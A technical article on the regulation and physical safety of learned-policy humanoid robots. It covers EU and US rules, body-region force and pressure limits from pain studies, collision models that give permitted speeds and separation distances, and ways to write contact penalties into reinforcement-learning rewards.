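The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), protects consumers as well as professional users. Its detailed safety requirements are in an annex. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but IBF Solutions explains that a correction moved the date.

Several of its provisions matter for robots with learned policies. A machine still counts as machinery if all it lacks is the software for an application its manufacturer foresees, so a company can't avoid the law by shipping a warehouse humanoid without its policy. Research machines built for temporary use in a laboratory are exempt. A company may show a noncompliant robot at a trade fair if a visible sign states that it doesn't comply. The company must still take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations, and a cordon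 within reach of the robot's arms would probably not be enough.

An update after sale can also have legal consequences if it counts as a "substantial modification" under the regulation. A digital change counts if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain further protection, such as additional measures to keep it stable. For example, a change could meet this definition if a warehouse owner retrains a humanoid's walking policy for speed and then has to add a support frame because the robot falls more often.

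The regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of product. According to European Parliament documents, two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping the arm when a camera detects a hand. A learned policy that only sorts parcels does not fall into either category.

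The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment or also those whose parameters changed during training and then stayed fixed. Most deployed models are the second kind. The narrow reading would exempt a neural network that detects people and never changes after it leaves the factory from compulsory outside assessment, while the broad reading would require assessment for almost any learned safety component. The word "evolving" fits the narrow reading better, but a fixed network can miss a crouching child just as easily as one that is still learning, so the case for an outside check doesn't depend on whether the network continues to learn.

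A separate law, the AI Act, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and a learned safety component could have fallen under both that law and the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

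For about a year and a half, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the AI-specific additions. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, stresses that the general safety requirements remain fully in force during that time. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, manufacturers can also gain a presumption of conformity by following them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery "so concerning" because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards once did. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, so whether workers lose any protection depends on the text that the Commission has yet to adopt.

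The Omnibus also left it unclear whether the policy that drives the robot is a safety component. Under the AI Act's amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people, or if its failure endangers them. A humanoid's walking policy has no protective purpose, but its failure endangers people nearby. The Omnibus's preamble is evidence against counting the policy, since it excludes systems intended solely for automation or better performance from having a safety function. However, that passage interprets only the part of the definition about purpose, so a careful manufacturer would plan for the possibility that the walking policy is a safety component.

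### The US position

The United States has no federal workplace rule specifically for robots. The *Robotics* page from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, states this and lists general rules that apply instead, including those on machine guarding and on isolating a machine's power before maintenance.

The industry standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Its first two parts adopt ISO 10218 as a US national standard. According to The Robot Report, Part 3, approved in October 2025, adds requirements for companies that use robots, which ISO does not cover. The standard is voluntary, and OSHA marks such documents as "NOT OSHA regulations", but it can still matter in an enforcement case. *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety offers clarification* (Mehta, 2025) links it to the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. A published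 standard makes it hard for an employer to argue that nobody had recognised the hazard. The robot chapter of OSHA's technical manual is not a rule either, but the agency may base a citation on it, according to *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, from the law firm Orr & Reno.

These duties fall on employers. They don't reach a robot that a family buys for its own use.

### What the rules require of a learned policy

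The ISO safety standards set requirements for machines and applications. Their scopes don't mention rewards, cost functions or preference data, and neither EU regulation prescribes a reward. A builder can train with any reward, even one with no term for people, and still comply if the finished application meets the requirements by other means, such as a fence. Even a carefully written penalty for touching people creates no presumption of conformity, because compliance depends on the robot's behaviour and protective equipment, not on the intentions behind its training.

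Rules on data come closest to covering the policy. ISO's working draft ISO/WD 26264-1 sets requirements for the quality, security and privacy of datasets for humanoid robots, from planning to disposal. It covers data used to train, select and evaluate models in industrial, service and medical robots, according to an ISO extract. The draft's summary doesn't mention labels for dangerous contact. In the EU, the requirements due by August 2028 should include the AI Act's rules on training data, but only for high-risk systems.

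The builder therefore has to translate safety requirements into a form the robot can use, for example by turning a contact limit in ISO 10218-2 into a threshold in a reward or constraint, or a foreseeable misuse into a training scenario. Nobody has standardised how to do this, and the research literature offers limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address standards, which lag behind the technology.

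### One humanoid in a warehouse and in a home

Suppose a manufacturer sells a two-legged humanoid to a warehouse in the EU in spring 2027. It carries boxes among trained staff, and the public can't enter. The Machinery Regulation applies. ISO 10218 covers hazards from the arms and grippers, such as trapping a worker's hand between a box and a shelf. No published standard covers a fall. The manufacturer can use the draft of ISO 25785-1 as a guide, but a draft brings no presumption of conformity, so the manufacturer has to show through its own risk assessment that the robot is acceptably safe when standing and walking.

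A learned vision system that stops the robot when someone comes close performs a safety function. If it keeps learning on site, an independent body must assess it. If it is frozen, people dispute whether it counts as "self-evolving", so the manufacturer would do well to ask an assessment body early or use a conventional sensor instead. A school visit would also take the site outside the scope of ISO 10218-2.

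In a US warehouse, the employer has a general duty to control recognised hazards and can use R15.06 as a guide for the arms. The rule on isolating power needs care with humanoids, because a standing one would fall if staff cut its power before clearing a jam. The procedure therefore has to begin with the robot seated or hanging from a support.

Now the manufacturer sells the same model to the 82-year-old woman with the tea and the visiting grandson. Because the robot will be used in a home, ISO 13482 applies instead of ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1, unless the manufacturer markets it for rehabilitation, which would make it a medical product. The builder has to rewrite the risk assessment for a toddler and a frail adult and choose the tests.

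EU law also becomes less certain, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits that description, but a humanoid that lifts people fits it poorly, even if it has a radio and does household chores. If authorities did treat the humanoid as an appliance, the compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety components would not apply. The AI Act's high-risk rules might then apply directly from August 2028, because the Omnibus took machinery out of their scope but not radio equipment. The manufacturer should settle the classification before training ends, because it determines which records of the training data someone may later ask to see.

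China's proposed ethics standard might require the woman to confirm before the robot puts its arms around her. On most mornings she could do that with a word. If she has dementia or has already begun to fall, she may not be able to answer. The builder must decide what the robot does then, and the published outline has no rule for this case.

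## Setting contact limits, speeds and distances

A rule such as "force exceeds the contact limit for the chest" needs a number before a robot or training program can use it. Many published numbers for collaborative robots come from a table in DGUV's 2017 information sheet that also appears in ISO/TS 15066. A builder who designs to ISO 10218-2 should check these numbers against the 2025 text of that standard. The limits determine how fast an arm may move where it could hit someone. Where no contact is acceptable, the builder instead needs the distance at which the robot must start slowing down.

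### Force, pressure and time

Force is the total push on the body, measured in newtons (N). A litre of milk resting on a hand pushes with about 10 N. Pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on, measured here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). The edge of a metal bracket hurts at a much lower force than a padded robot arm does, because it presses on a smaller area.

The research institute Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg studied both quantities for the German accident insurers. In its final report, Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two limits in one curve. If p is the highest permitted pressure, F the highest permitted force and A the contact area, the robot may push with

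- p × A, as long as A is smaller than F/p
- F, for any larger area.

For the breastbone, DGUV sets the pressure limit p at 120 N/cm² and the force limit F at 140 N, so p determines the allowed force for contact areas below about 1.2 cm² and F determines it for larger ones. A flat-ended peg of 0.8 cm² may push with up to 96 N. A padded plate of 20 cm² may push with up to 140 N, which is a pressure of only 7 N/cm². The force limit still matters for the plate because a soft, wide push can overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

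In real contacts, pressure peaks at edges and corners, so a builder has to check both the force and pressure limits. A contact fails if it exceeds either. According to DGUV, most designs depend on how the robot clamps a hand or forearm, where pressure is usually the deciding factor because of the edges of tools and workpieces. Rounding those edges or adding padding can then help more than slowing the robot.

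Behrens and Pliske explain the two limits by how pain signals travel. Nerve endings send their signals to a point in the spinal cord that passes them on only when their sum is large enough. That sum can come from a few strong signals under a sharp corner or many weak ones under a wide plate. These nerve endings are denser in some parts of the body than in others, which is one reason the limits differ by region.

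Another reason is that tissue stiffness varies across the body. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) used impact tests to calculate the force needed to compress each body site by a further millimetre. It was about 233 N on the forehead, where thin skin covers bone, and less than 2 N on the abdomen.

People tolerate a higher force in a short impact than in a slow squeeze, and Behrens and Pliske found this difference at every body site they tested. Clamping and impact have separate limits because of this difference and because a trapped hand is under load for longer. DGUV sets most of its impact limits by doubling the clamping limits.

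### Limits for the hand, chest, face and skull

| Body region | Clamping force | Clamping pressure | Impact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No value |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No value |

The pressure limits are given as ranges because they vary between points within a body region. For example, the limit is 190 N/cm² for the back of the weaker hand, 260 N/cm² for the palm, and 300 N/cm² for the pad of the stronger hand's forefinger.

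Although there are no impact values for the face and skull, DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head altogether, even under foreseeable misuse such as leaning over the work to see better. If the builder can't fully achieve that, such contacts must be kept to a minimum and measured. The eyes and larynx must never be points of contact. The builder can keep the arm below head height, move its large, fast motions down towards the table, turn edges away from the operator and put a transparent guard where some risk remains.

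The table's 300 N impact limit for the neck is hard to defend. The doctors who advised Fraunhofer refused to allow any tests on the neck muscle, because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to it. They feared that a volunteer could briefly lose consciousness and fall.

Keeping the arm below head height works for an adult standing at a bench, but not for a three-year-old in a living room, whose face is about level with a table top. When a robot sets a mug down on the table, its gripper is at the child's eye height, so the robot has to know where the child is.

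The table doesn't cover sharp objects. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot. Earlier work from Fraunhofer classed contact areas of 0.5 cm² as sharp, and the point of a screw is far smaller. In the handover from the open palm, the builder can't make the screw safe by lowering the pressure limit and has to keep its point away from the skin.

### The experiments behind the limits

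The pressure limits in DGUV's table come from an experiment at the University Medical Center in Mainz, and the force limits come from a review of 180 publications.

The Mainz researchers pressed a small metal probe against 100 volunteers at 29 sites on the body. Each volunteer stopped the test when the pressure became painful. DGUV used the third quartile of the results as the limit. Three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure, so a contact at the limit would hurt most of them slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that an incidental touch must cause no pain.

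The review behind the force limits aimed to keep any harm below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries by severity. The force column of the table is therefore meant to prevent injury, while the other column is meant to prevent pain, although guides often describe all the limits as pain thresholds.

Fraunhofer set out to replace the literature values with measurements. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at 28 body sites on 112 volunteers, none of whom was injured. For clamping, the researchers used an algometer, a device that pushes a probe into the body and records the force. An operator cranked the probe forward at 1 millimetre per second, and the volunteer held a switch that made it spring back. For impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5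 kilograms, which struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold lay between the last two blows, so they took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow.

The team proposed clamping limits well below DGUV's for much of the body, including 60 to 80 N instead of 140 N on the chest and 60 N instead of 210 N on the shoulder joint. For the hand, however, they proposed clamping limits of 120 to 160 N, on either side of the existing 140 N, and an impact limit for the palm of 330 N, above the existing 280 N. They also found that doubling the clamping limit gives only a rough estimate of the impact limit. For blunt contact, the measured ratio between the two averaged 1.8 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so doubling sets the impact limit too high at some sites.

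Women had lower thresholds than men at many sites. Sex made a statistically significant difference in 45 of the 96 combinations of site and type of load. Behrens and colleagues built this into a formula that gives a limit for any mix of men and women. Rearranged, it is

limit = exp(β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q/(1 − q)))

where x is the share of men in the group, q is the share of people who would already feel pain at the limit, and β₀, β₁ and α are values fitted for each site. For a blunt push on the breastbone they are 3.61, 0.64 and 0.30. The team chose q = 0.75, as in the Mainz limits, and x = 0.7 for a mostly male factory, which gives 80 N. For women alone the same formula gives about 51 N, and for men alone about 97 N.

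The choice of q matters even more. If a builder wants nine out of ten women to feel no pain, q is 0.1 and the limit drops to about 19 N. That figure is uncertain because only 13 women took these tests, but a pain limit clearly depends a lot on which people it is meant to protect and how many of them are allowed to feel pain.

### Where the studies disagree

The Fraunhofer team also repeated the Mainz experiment with 11 people and the same kind of probe. The Mainz pressures were almost three times as high on average. The largest gap was on the abdomen, where the 90th percentile was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg. Behrens and colleagues doubt the Mainz figure. Soft tissue spreads a load, so a pressure of 335 N/cm² on the abdomen should correspond to a force of about 335 N, but the Mainz team reported only 36 N there.

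Their own pressure values are also weak, because the sensor film did not cover the whole probe and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. They began a computer analysis to check the method but ran out of budget. The sample of eleven people is also too small to be conclusive.

A third set of numbers comes from *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a Korean study that tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 body sites. The average pain threshold ranged from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. The third quartile was 119 N/cm² for the palm, less than half of DGUV's limit, and 124 N/cm² for the forehead, close to DGUV's 130.

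These men may have stopped later than the volunteers in Germany, because the researchers told them that the threshold was about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. That is more than the "slight pain" in the Fraunhofer instructions. Such differences in wording could shift a whole set of limits.

In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed on 29 body sites on 40 men in their twenties, recording both when pain began and when the men could bear no more. The table below compares the third quartiles for blunt clamping with DGUV's limits and those Fraunhofer proposed.

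| Site | DGUV limit | Fraunhofer, onset of pain | Korean men, onset of pain | Korean men, most they could bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm, weaker hand | 140 N | 150 N | 84 N | 395 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 80 N | 50 N | 246 N |
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 60 N | 45 N | 255 N |
| Middle of forehead | 130 N | 110 N | 111 N | 413 N |
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 40 N | 36 N | 110 N |

Both studies put the onset of pain on the breastbone and shoulder far below the existing force limits. The Korean pressure measurements are more worrying because the most the men could bear on the palm of the weaker hand was 273 N/cm², barely above DGUV's limit of 260 N/cm², which is supposed to mark the onset of pain.

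Less data is available to compare for impacts. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum of about 13 kilograms at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The third quartile of pain thresholds for the upper arm was 272 N with a rounded metal cylinder and 168 N with a wedge. The existing limit is 300 N, and Fraunhofer's figure is 115 N. Han, Park and colleagues left the arm free to move, whereas Fraunhofer strapped it in place and used a smaller contact surface. The difference between the cylinder and wedge results alone shows that one force value per body part can't cover every shape of robot.

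All these experiments leave out the people a home robot is most likely to meet. Fraunhofer's volunteers were aged 16 to 67, and doctors had screened out anyone with a condition that might cause complications. The Korean studies tested only men, none older than 50. None of the teams derived limits for children or frail people, so the builder of the tea-carrying robot has no measured limit for the grandmother or the boy.

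### From a force limit to a speed

A simple collision model can convert a force limit into a speed limit for the robot. In this model, the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment, the spring has absorbed the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², where

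μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. A spring compressed by a distance x stores ½kx² and pushes back with a force kx. Setting the two energies equal gives x = v√(μ/k), so the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

and the highest permitted speed is the force limit divided by √(μk).

Suppose the arm has an effective mass, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, of 12 kilograms. Effective mass depends on the arm's posture and load, and 12 kilograms lies between the two pendulum masses that Behrens and colleagues chose to represent collaborative robots. The stiffness values of 75 N/mm for the hand and 25 N/mm for the chest come from DGUV, and the body masses are assumptions. The impact limit is 280 N in each case.

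| Contact | Body mass | Stiffness | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand held against a bench | Cannot move | 75 N/mm | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |

For the free hand, k is 75,000 N/m and √(0.57 × 75,000) is about 207, so 280 N corresponds to 1.35 m/s. The chest is softer but so much heavier that the arm has to move at less than half that speed.

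The last row applies when the worker's palm is resting on the bench as the gripper comes down for the screw. The hand can't recoil, so the calculation uses the full 12 kilograms and the permitted speed falls by more than three-quarters. The lower speed limits only the first peak in force. DGUV allows that brief peak to reach the impact limit during clamping, but the force that remains afterwards has to stay below 140 N at any approach speed, so the builder has to limit the arm's steady push separately.

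The formula also shows how design changes affect the permitted speed. Doubling the arm's effective mass to 24 kilograms lowers the limit for the chest from 0.58 to 0.46 m/s, but hardly changes it for the free hand because the hand's mass is so small. Padding as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the chest limit from 0.58 to about 0.82 m/s.

There is also little time to react. In this model the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds after contact, which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 30 for the chest. Han and colleagues measured similar times, 28 to 41 milliseconds, on arms and thighs. A policy that receives new camera images a few times a second can't soften such a blow after it has begun, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

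### What the collision model leaves out

Unlike a simple spring, tissue stiffens as it is compressed, and it resists a fast push more than a slow one. According to Behrens and Zimmermann, the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature survey that nobody had verified by experiment. Their own value for the breastbone, 26 N/mm, is close to the 25 N/mm used for the chest above. Their value for the forehead, 233 N/mm, is higher than the 150 N/mm that DGUV lists and would raise the predicted force there by about a quarter.

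The model also leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the first impact, and the arm attached to the hand, which makes the hand harder to move than a free 0.6-kilogram mass. It predicts force but not pressure, so a corner can exceed the pressure limit at a speed that keeps the predicted force within its limit. It doesn't cover a second impact either, such as a person hitting the floor after the robot pushes them over.

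Behrens and colleagues call the model a considerable simplification but report that it estimates peak force well. The choice of force limit affects the permitted speed more than most of these errors do. Replacing the 280 N chest limit with the 110 N impact limit proposed by Fraunhofer lowers the permitted speed from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. A builder should therefore use the formula to choose a starting speed, then measure the forces on the finished robot.

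### From a speed to a distance

Many useful movements are faster than 0.58 m/s, and a robot carrying a knife or hot tea shouldn't touch anyone at any speed. The alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the smallest permitted distance as

S = v_H(T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + D_S + C + Z

where v_H is the speed at which the person approaches, v_R the robot's speed towards the person, T_R the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and T_S the time the robot then needs to stop. D_S is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor notices, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

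Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot is still.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers 0.15 metres while braking.

The sum is 0.89 metres before adding the margins C and Z, which can be large. An outstretched arm may be well inside the danger zone if the sensor tracks only the person's torso.

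Most of the distance comes from the person moving while the robot reacts and stops, so shortening either time saves more space than the cut in the robot's own travel. At half the speed with the same braking strength, the robot would stop in 0.15 seconds and need only about 0.49 metres. It can therefore keep working near people if it slows as they approach, instead of stopping at a fixed line.

Delay increases the required distance. If the robot relied on a vision-language-action model that processes a new image only every half second, T_R would be 0.5 seconds and the distance would grow to 1.93 metres. That would keep the robot at a standstill in most kitchens. A separate, faster sensor avoids this delay.

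The standard walking speed also assumes adults at work. If the grandson runs at 3 m/s, the required distance in the original example increases from 0.89 to 1.45 metres. If hard braking could topple a balancing robot, the distance must also cover the area it could fall on.

The builder of an arm that places a screw in a person's palm needs both methods. Separation works while the arm swings back to the screw box at full speed. During the handover, the gripper has to come within millimetres of the skin, so the builder has to rely on contact limits instead.

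### Whether pain is the right measure

Several of the researchers who measured the onset of pain question its use as a limit. Han and colleagues argue that this limit slows robots more than safety requires. When they pressed on the men until they could bear no more pain, few had even minor bruising and none needed hospital treatment. They suggest basing the limits on the most pain a person can bear. Behrens and colleagues also expect pain limits to make robots slow. They cite early results in which bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the force that first caused pain, and call for discussion of limits closer to injury.

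Existing force limits are already well above the measured onset of pain, which weakens the case for a higher limit. For impact to the chest, Fraunhofer's value is 110 N and the existing limit is 280 N, slightly less than three times as high. For clamping at the shoulder joint, the measured value is 60 N and the existing limit is 210 N, more than three times as high. Raising the present force limits because pain limits are too strict would therefore count the same margin twice.

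The evidence from maximum bearable pain also comes from 40 healthy young men who expected the push and could stop it. A worker hit without warning may jerk away and strike their head on a shelf. People may also refuse to work beside a machine that regularly hurts them, even if it leaves no bruise. Pain is also a more practical basis for limits than injury. Park and colleagues point out that accurate data on mild injury didn't exist and that collecting them raises ethical problems, because researchers would have to injure people.

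In homes, the limits may be too lax. DGUV's sheet excludes household, service and medical robots. It also relies on trapped people being able to free themselves, for example by releasing the robot's brakes, which a toddler can't be expected to do.

Pain may also be a less reliable warning of injury in older people. In Park and colleagues' study, men over 30 had higher pain thresholds than younger men at every site. If that trend continues into old age, which the study can't show, an 82-year-old might not feel pain until the load is higher than a young worker's threshold, although her skin and bones are more easily damaged. A limit based on the onset of pain would then protect her least. Until someone measures safe loads for such people, a builder can use a much lower percentile than the factory limits do, keep the robot slow and light, and treat the result as a cautious guess.

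Caregiving robots raise a different objection, because they have to push on people to help them. If a robot took a third of a 60-kilogram woman's weight as she stood up, it would push on her with almost 200 N. If that load went through her chest, it would exceed the clamping limit of 140 N, so the robot would not be allowed to lift her. But spread over 250 cm² of padding, the same load would produce a pressure of less than 1 N/cm², far below the pressure limit of 120 N/cm².

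The experiments also provide little evidence about how long or in which direction a robot may safely push. When Fraunhofer clamped the breastbone, the probe sank in by 9 millimetres on average at 1 millimetre per second, so the load lasted about nine seconds, much less than a massage. The algometer measured force only along its own axis, so the results can't show how much sideways drag on the skin causes pain, such as when a robot arm slides up under someone's armpits.

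When a robot deliberately supports a person, the builder needs separate limits, agreed with clinicians and that person, on pressure, sideways force, duration and how quickly the load may change. The ordinary contact limits can still apply to parts of the robot that have no reason to touch the person. For an elbow joint passing the person's face, the limit should be no contact.

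## Writing contact into the reward

A contact limit affects a policy only if training uses it, most directly through a reward term that falls as the robot pushes harder on a person. Mulkana and colleagues tried this with the arm that picks small objects out of a hand. Adding a force term to the reaching reward cut the share of simulated attempts that exceeded 50 newtons from 52% to 13%, and their full reward cut it to 0.2%.

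### Picking objects from a simulated hand

The simulated robot is a small UR3e arm with a two-finger gripper. The hand is a flat plate that weighs 0.5 kilograms, holds a 2-gram object and appears in a new place on each attempt. An attempt ends when the robot grasps the object or runs out of steps. The researchers trained each version of the policy with five random seeds and evaluated it over 1,000 attempts.

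The policy takes nine numbers as input, none of which measures force. The simulator calculates the force on the hand, but only the reward uses it. The policy therefore can't ease off when the hand meets resistance and has to learn an approach that ends gently.

The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Reaching** deducts the distance between gripper and hand at each step and pays 500 points when the gripper reaches the object.
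- **Force** is zero without contact. During contact it is positive below 50 N and negative above.
- **Jerk** depends on how much one step differs from the one before, and is meant to keep the motion smooth.
- **Proximity** multiplies the length of the step by the relative distance to the hand, so long steps earn more far from the hand than close to it.

The researchers compared five sets of weights.

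| Reaching | Force | Jerk | Proximity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 52% of attempts |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 13%, with no loss of speed |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overly cautious movement |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More even speed, but still an abrupt approach |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Over 50 N in 0.2%, median peak force below 10 N |

The last version differs from the second in three weights, so the results don't show which changes caused the drop from 13% to 0.2%. Doubling the force weight alone made the robot overly cautious. The results suggest that the policy also needed some guidance about speed during the approach, before there was any force to measure.

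The paper has some small inconsistencies. It reports one violation in 1,000 attempts as 0.2%, but that is 0.1%. The success rate is 87.7% in the abstract and 87.17% in the results. The printed formula gives the jerk term a plus sign, which would reward jerky motion, although the text describes a penalty. Anyone who copies the formula would need to change the sign.

None of this changes the main result, but about one attempt in eight failed, which affects how to interpret that result. A robot that never reaches the hand can't press on it, so a builder should count violations per contact as well as per attempt.

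### A threshold that only sets a price

For a force of F newtons on the hand, the force term is

- 50 × (1 − F/50), if F is at most 50
- −50 × (F − 50)/50, if F is above 50.

Both expressions simplify to 50 − F, so nothing changes at the threshold. Going from 45 to 55 N lowers the reward as much as going from 5 to 15 N. A threshold of 20 N would have lowered the reward for every contact by the same amount, giving the robot no more incentive to make soft contact instead of hard contact.

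In the full reward the force term has a weight of 2. Leaving out the jerk and proximity terms, a contact that reaches the object earns

500 + 2 × (50 − F) = 600 − 2F

which stays positive until F reaches 300 N. That is six times the threshold and above DGUV's 280 N impact limit for the hand. The true break-even point is slightly higher, because a robot that stays away from the hand loses points for distance at every step.

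The reward also determines how much extra force a robot can use to reach the object sooner without lowering its score. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the object with 38 N scores about as well as reaching it ten steps later with 10 N.

The trained policy doesn't hit the hand with 300 N, because hitting harder adds no reward in itself and a gentle approach takes little extra time. A force penalty works well when gentleness is easy, but less well when someone changes the rest of the reward. If a builder doubles the bonus to 1,000 points to get a higher success rate, the break-even force rises to 550 N, even though the force term hasn't changed.

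Averaging causes a further problem, because training maximises expected reward. If the penalty is proportional to force, a policy that presses with 5 N in 99 attempts and 300 N in the hundredth receives the same average penalty as one that always presses with about 8 N, even though the 300 N press is far more likely to injure a person's hand.

A large penalty for crossing the threshold doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the robot lost 10,000 points for each contact above 50 N and earned 580 for each gentle one. Attempting contact would still raise its score on average as long as fewer than about one contact in 18 crossed the threshold. A penalty inside the reward, however large, therefore discourages excessive force but doesn't set a limit on it. Setting a limit requires a separate measure of unsafe contact that training must keep below a fixed value, an approach that Mulkana and colleagues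 also tested for comparison.

### Choosing what to penalise

A fixed penalty for any touch is the simplest option. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), which describes a robot that learns from videos of people, deducts 3 points when the robot collides with itself or the ground and 1.5 when it collides with an object. A fixed penalty also suits contact that should never happen, such as an elbow joint touching someone's face, and the training program only has to detect the touch. But the penalty is the same for a light brush as for a hard blow, so when the robot can't avoid touching someone, the reward doesn't encourage it to be gentle.

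A penalty that starts at a threshold can leave light contact free. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained an arm to assemble parts with the term

−β × max(0, F − F_th)

where F_th is the threshold and β sets how much each newton above it costs. Here the threshold does affect behaviour, because force costs nothing below it. The policy also receives F_th as an input, and the researchers varied it during training, so an operator can choose a lower value later without retraining.

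In their tests on a real arm, the gentler policy also succeeded more often, inserting an 8-millimetre peg in 84% of trials, compared with 64% and 71% for two versions trained without the penalty. In a nut-threading task, the nut always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty. The effect on force was less clear. The mean force was 5.5 N, compared with 6.9 N for the 64% version, but the maximum was slightly higher, at 12.8 N instead of 11.9 N.

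Some tasks need more force than a low threshold allows. For a snap-fit connector that needed 15 N, Noseworthy and colleagues started with a threshold of 7.5 N and had the robot raise it after each failed attempt. Raising the threshold this way is sensible for a plastic connector but would be dangerous near a person, because a finger could be blocking the part.

**A steeper penalty** makes rare hard contacts count for more. If a policy presses with 5 N in 99 attempts and 300 N in one, a penalty proportional to force gives it the same average score as always pressing with about 8 N. A penalty that grows with the square of the force raises that equivalent to about 30 N. However, policies are clumsy early in training, so they collect huge penalties and may learn to avoid the person altogether.

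The penalty can also depend on how suddenly the force rises. In Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for a robot hand depends on m, the increase in force from one step to the next:

penalty = m × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2))))

The penalty is about 0.12 points for a force increase of 1 N, 1 point for 2 N and nearly 4 points for 4 N, so sudden blows are penalized much more than small adjustments. But a robot could clamp someone's hand slowly with little penalty. It would lose about 7 points in total by adding half a newton per step until the force reached 140 N, while a sudden push of 20 N would lose it 20. The reward for a robot near people therefore needs a separate term for sustained force, just as the standards have separate limits for clamping and impact.

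When touch is the purpose of the task, designers can use a **comfort band**, which rewards forces between a minimum and a maximum. *Rhythm* (2026) uses one for two interacting humanoids. The minimum ensures that they press firmly enough to be stable, and the maximum discourages violent collisions. The reward also penalises any contact between parts that shouldn't touch. A band suits a handshake or a hug, for which zero force would be a failure, but it also gives the robot an incentive to seek contact.

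Force alone doesn't distinguish a padded arm from the corner of a bracket. At 50 N, the threshold in Mulkana and colleagues' reward, contact over an area smaller than about 0.19 cm² would exceed DGUV's pressure limit for the palm. Penalizing pressure would account for contact area, but it requires a simulator that models contact areas realistically and, on a real robot, a skin of small sensors.

**Kinetic energy** is easier to calculate because it depends only on the robot's effective mass and speed, so a training program can penalise it before any contact. Zhang and colleagues describe energy limits as a complement to force limits, which can also cover how quickly the force changes and its impulse, the force added up over time. A penalty on kinetic energy can't replace force limits, since a gripper slowly closing on a finger has almost no kinetic energy. Mulkana and colleagues use kinetic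 energy in a separate filter instead of in the reward.

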